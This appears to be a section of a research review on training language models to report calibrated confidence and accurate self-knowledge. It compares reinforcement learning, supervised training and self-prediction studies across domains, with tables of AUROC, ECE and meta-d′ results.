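Rewarding right answers doesn't by itself make a model well calibrated. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) argues that these rewards can only reinforce answers the model already produces, and that the model already gives those answers a very high probability. In that study, supervised training on examples improved accuracy less than reinforcement learning did but left the model much better calibrated, even in new domains. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data in three ways and found that supervised training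 could restore calibration after reinforcement learning had damaged it.

There is less evidence on whether ordinary training harms self-assessment more in some domains than in others. Liu and colleagues cite an early version of Cacioli's TriviaQA study, which suggested that preference training may be especially harmful in science. The corrected results also suggest this. In science, confidence removed 26% of the uncertainty about correctness for the base Llama 3 8B model and 14% for the instruction-tuned one. In sports, it removed 27% for the base model and 35% for the tuned one. These figures come from only one pair of models and aren't corrected for difficulty.

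### Rewarding accurate confidence

The version of the model that Damani and colleagues rewarded for accurate confidence improved in calibration and sensitivity and lost almost no accuracy. The AUROC on the other tests is an average of each test's separate result, so the model can't have achieved it just by telling easy tests from hard ones. Damani and colleagues removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so the model may partly have learned to notice missing evidence. But noticing missing evidence wouldn't help on trivia questions, which come without paragraphs.

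The reward affected calibration more than the instructions did. Telling the ordinary version to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA only from 37 points to 34.

In a second experiment, training on mathematics with the calibration reward gave an AUROC of .67 in mathematics and .60 on other subjects. Adding a short supervised stage of 500 examples beforehand raised these to .78 and .66, but accuracy on the other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

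Later researchers have had trouble getting the same gains from other models. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used this reward to train Qwen3-8B, which had already learned to reason at length. The model's ECE fell, but its AUROC did not rise.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the confidences the model states before training. In three models they examined, fewer than 5% of answers came with a confidence below 50%, and even wrong answers mostly had high confidence. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce or discourage outputs the model produces. If the model states 30% once in a thousand attempts, training almost never rewards that choice, even where it would have received a higher reward. They prove, for a simplified model of this choice, that the push towards or away from a confidence is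 at most proportional to how often the model states it. Qwen3-8B therefore shifted between the few high values it already used, which improved the average without separating right answers from wrong ones.

The trained model's confidence also differed little between two sets of mathematics problems of unequal difficulty. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on Math500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

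Their remedy is a supervised stage before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and set the target confidence for each answer halfway between the model's success rate on the question and that answer's score (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, a right answer has a target of 80% and a wrong one 30%. They then train on equal numbers of answers for each target, so that training covers the whole confidence scale. Adding this stage to five kinds of reinforcement learning improved ECE and AUROC over 16 benchmarks. Average confidence on a benchmark also followed accuracy more closely, which is a form of between-domain sensitivity. However, the benchmarks differ in difficulty as well as subject, so the model may have learned to recognise tests that are hard for any model.

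Xi and colleagues had a similar failure with Qwen3-14B. They trained it on TriviaQA for 437 steps with a reward like that of Damani and colleagues. Its average confidence stayed between 91% and 93%, although its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. They say they tuned these runs only lightly. Supervised training from the same starting point reduced the ECE to 3.1 points. Damani and colleagues may have succeeded because they started from a base model, which had not yet had the training that narrows a model's confidence, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

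A large improvement in calibration can come mostly from a lower average confidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to state its confidence while carrying out household tasks in a text-based simulation. The success rate, counted over steps, was 5.7%. Average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, depending on the training method. According to the paper, much of the improvement in ECE and Brier score came from the model learning how rarely it succeeds.

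Training improved sensitivity somewhat. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. But training didn't help the model choose between whole tasks. In the half of the tasks where it was most confident, it succeeded 35% to 36% of the time, compared with 36% before. For the patent firm, a model trained this way might be better at detecting when a piece of work is going wrong, but no better at identifying which jobs the firm should give it.

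*CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. It warns that methods that improve only ECE or only AUROC can make the other metric worse.

### Teaching confidence with examples

Steyvers and colleagues give the clearest evidence that supervised training can improve sensitivity in subjects a model didn't train on. They trained GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B on confidence targets based on how often repeated answers agreed. These are the results for GPT-4.1 mini after it trained on the first three sets of questions together:

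| Test questions | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (trained) | .52 | .67 | 61 points | 4 points |
| School mathematics (trained) | .53 | .77 | 75 points | 6 points |
| TriviaQA (trained) | .75 | .86 | 42 points | 8 points |
| Common misconceptions (new) | .67 | .73 | 10 points | 18 points |
| Medicine (new) | .71 | .75 | 23 points | 18 points |
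| Law (new) | .58 | .63 | 33 points | 20 points |

Accuracy hardly changed, so greater competence doesn't explain the higher AUROCs. The gains in new subjects were small, averaging .05 (interval .02 to .07). In law, where the patent firm needs help most, the trained model's AUROC was still only .63. Calibration got worse on questions about common misconceptions, so a correction learned in some subjects can worsen calibration in others.

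The AUROC for MMLU-Pro pools all subjects, so some of the rise from .52 to .67 could come from the model learning which subjects it is weak in rather than from better judgment of answers within a subject. Steyvers and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

A further experiment compared the main version, in which the level of agreement was corrected to match how often such answers were right, with one in which the model learned to state the uncorrected level. The AUROCs were about the same, but the ECE was 27 points higher on average without the correction. Learning to report agreement had therefore improved sensitivity, and the correction had removed bias.

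The new ability didn't transfer between question formats. Training on numerical confidence didn't make the models better at choosing which of two questions they were more likely to get right (a change of .00, interval −.02 to .03), and training on those choices didn't make the numbers more informative. Training on both together worked better for numerical confidence, raising GPT-4.1 mini's AUROC to .79 in medicine and .66 in law. Llama, though, did worse at comparisons after joint training than after training on comparisons alone. If training a model to rate single answers doesn't improve even its comparisons of two questions, the firm has little reason to assume that it will improve the model's claims about whole domains.

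### What carries over to new subjects

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer investigated what a model learns from such training. They trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability each model would give to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the researchers left whole topics out of the training data.

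On the held-out topics, the predictions correlated with actual accuracy at .73 on average, compared with .04 for the confidence the models stated before training. These figures exaggerate how much training improved the models' ability to report their own accuracy, because the earlier confidence was a number the model wrote, while the later prediction came from a probe reading the model's internal state. The trained versions could also no longer answer the questions, because the researchers had trained them only to make predictions.

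The more useful finding concerns what the predictions followed. Yax and colleagues compared accuracy with consistency, which they define as

consistency = 1 − (entropy of the answer probabilities) / log(number of options)

Entropy is highest when a model gives every option the same probability, so consistency runs from 0 in that case to 1 when the model always picks the same option. If a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is .88, but its accuracy on that question is only .01 if the favoured option is wrong.

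On unfamiliar medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (.94) than with accuracy (.81). The model never predicted an accuracy below chance (25%), although it did worse than that on many questions because it reliably chose the same wrong option. In arithmetic, where the held-out topics were similar to the training topics, its predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (.99) than with consistency (.84). Yax and colleagues found that models learned to track consistency early in training and that this carried over to other datasets. The models learned to track accuracy later, and only for questions close to the training data.

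This would explain why the gains in medicine and law were modest. Training in one subject can teach a model to detect when it is guessing in another. It is much less likely to expose an entrenched misconception about patent law, because the model gives the same wrong answer consistently. To catch such errors, the firm would need to train the model on patent law questions with correct answers.

### An attempt to repair one weak domain

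Cacioli tried to improve Llama 3 8B Instruct's confidence in the domain where it was worst at judging its own answers, which seemed to be science, by training it to be more confident in its correct science answers. Before training, Cacioli published the hypotheses that training on science would raise meta-d′ in science, would do no harm in the other three domains, and would raise meta-d′ in science more than training on all four domains or on geography would.

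Each kind of training used 651 examples. The table gives the results on 616 new science questions. The gap is the difference in average log-probability between right and wrong answers.

| Version | Accuracy in science | Gap | Meta-d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 69.6% | .076 | .663 |
| Trained on science | 67.4% | .152 | .544 |
| Trained on all four domains | 67.9% | .123 | .585 |
| Trained on geography | 67.2% | .133 | .406 |

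The results supported none of the four hypotheses. Training on science doubled the gap, but meta-d′ fell slightly instead of rising. A wider gap doesn't necessarily mean confidence separates right from wrong answers better. If training doubled every log-probability, the gap would double, but the answers would stay in the same order. Cacioli sorted the confidences into eight groups of equal size, so only their order affected meta-d′.

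Training on geography widened the gap in science almost as much as training on science did. This suggests the training changed how the model expressed confidence in general and taught it little about science.

The experiment was too imprecise to rule out even a very large improvement. The difference in meta-d′ between science training and all-domain training was −.04, with an interval from −.46 to .42, and the untrained model's meta-d′ was only .66. Meta-d′ is also a doubtful measure for open-ended questions like these.

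Cacioli blames the failure on the change of number format between diagnosis and test, because science was no longer a weak domain by M-ratio in the second format. But science had the lowest AUROC of any domain in both formats, so training on it was still a reasonable choice. AUROCs for the trained versions would have been a better test of whether the training worked, but the published results don't include them.

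### Comparing generations of models

Companies rarely release versions of the same model with and without honesty training, but researchers can compare successive models on the same questions. In the 33-model MMLU study, Cacioli examined how newer models responded to questions that their predecessors had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70.

| Older and newer model | Questions | Newer model right | Change in confidence where still wrong |
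|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 | 80 | 35% | −7.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.7 | 80 | 45% | −6.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 | 66 | 38% | +0.2 points |
| Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B | 321 | 83% | −2.7 points |

AUROC rose in both families, from .708 to .798 between Opus 4.1 and 4.5 and from .565 to .771 between the two Gemma models. Cacioli argues that the families improved in different ways. On questions that both Opus models got wrong, confidence fell from 89 in Opus 4.1 to 81 in Opus 4.5. Gemma 4 mostly stopped making the earlier Gemma model's errors, but its average confidence in its new errors was 91, so it was still poor at detecting its mistakes.

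The evidence for better monitoring in Opus 4.5 is weaker than it appears in the table. Its confidence also fell, from 86 to 78, on the questions it now got right, so within this set of 80 questions it was slightly more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Its confidence may have reflected the difficulty of these questions as a group without distinguishing the ones it would get wrong. That would still raise the AUROC over the whole test, where most questions are easier.

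Some fall in confidence is also likely because Cacioli chose questions on which the older model had been confident, and another model's confidence on them will tend to be nearer its own average. This effect is probably small, since the comparison between Opus 4.5 and 4.7 selected questions in the same way and found no fall.

These results can't be evidence for honesty training. Successive models can differ in size, data and every stage of training, and there is no version of Opus 4.5 trained the same way but without rewards for honesty. Gemma 4's pattern would also appear if some of the MMLU questions had leaked into its training data. The comparison pools all subjects, so it doesn't show whether either family became better at judging itself in a domain where it had been weak.

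### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

A more direct approach is to train a model to predict records of its own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* reports training four models this way to predict their tendency to agree with statements. On kinds of statement absent from the training data, the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour rose from .46 to .93 for Llama 3.3 70B and from −.17 to .72 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

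The training also changed the behaviour the models were learning to predict. The change was small for Gemma 4 31B but large for Llama, and Blandfort and Pawar say that after training, Llama partly described how it had behaved before. The same could happen with competence. If the records used to teach a model that it is weak in physics also teach it some physics, they will be out of date by the end of training. The firm has to measure accuracy again after training before it checks the model's claims.

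A second problem is that training can make a model behave more like other models. On an evaluation of demographic bias, training raised the correlation between Gemma's descriptions of its behaviour and its actual behaviour by .41. But predictions based only on other models' behaviour also became more correlated with Gemma's, by .12, because Gemma had become more like them. Only the remaining .29 could reflect knowledge specific to Gemma.

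The gains from training were also narrow. Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training of Binder and colleagues, in which a model learns to predict simple properties of its next reply. Llama's accuracy at this rose from 46% to 74%, but its descriptions of its general tendencies hardly improved (an average correlation of .18 before and .19 after). Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model preparing a reply already has information about that reply, which training can teach it to report, but that it can only memorise a rate over many situations, because no single reply contains that rate. Accuracy in a domain is such a rate. To test this hypothesis, they propose looking for such rates in models' internal activations.

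Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, trained models on a wider range of questions about themselves, including how likely they were to answer a question correctly and whether a change to the prompt would change their answer. Even strong models can get such questions wrong. For example, GPT-5.5 predicted that adding a misleading statement to a school mathematics problem would not change its answer, but the statement changed it from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts.

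The researchers scored each model by how much better it predicted than a simple rule that ignores the particular question, such as always predicting the model's average accuracy. Without this comparison, a model whose answers change in only 5% of cases could score 95% by always predicting no change. The researchers drew the training data from about 100 datasets and tested on four others. Reinforcement learning improved the overall score in three families of open models, and some of the improvement carried over to kinds of question not used in training.

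Zeng and colleagues do not claim that the models learned to introspect. Experiments that moved the training from one model to another suggested that the gains don't depend consistently on privileged access. Most of the training labels recorded the model's behaviour before training, so here too the labels could become inaccurate as training changed that behaviour.

### Which studies tested claims about whole domains

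The studies that changed a model's training under controlled conditions measured different parts of self-knowledge:

| Study | Calibration or bias | Sensitivity | Claims about whole domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, only average confidence on each benchmark |
| Xi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* | Yes | Yes | No |
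| Steyvers and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yax and colleagues | No | Correlation with accuracy on each question | No |
| Cacioli, on science | No | Meta-d′ | No |
| Zeng and colleagues | No | Predicted success on single questions | No |
| *Strangers to Themselves* | No | No | Yes, but after training on other behaviour |

Only *Strangers to Themselves* compared models' claims about their accuracy in different subjects before and after training. When the models had only a description of the MMLU test, their claims became more accurate in just one case. After DeepSeek V4 Flash was trained to predict properties of its replies, the correlation between its claimed and measured accuracy rose from −.13 to .08. The correlation fell from .23 to between .16 and .20 for Gemma after three kinds of training, and from .18 to .08 for one version of Llama. When the models could see the questions, the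 results were mixed. The correlation rose from .21 to .50 for one version of DeepSeek and fell from .56 to .38 for one version of Llama.

These results provide little evidence about honesty training, because none of the models had been trained on records of its own accuracy or rewarded for admitting its limits. MMLU subjects also leave little room for improvement in knowledge specific to one model. Yin and colleagues asked finished models for claims about the same kind of subjects but did not retrain them. None of these studies asked a model which domains it was good at, trained it for honesty, and then checked its new claims against newly measured accuracy in domains left out of the training.
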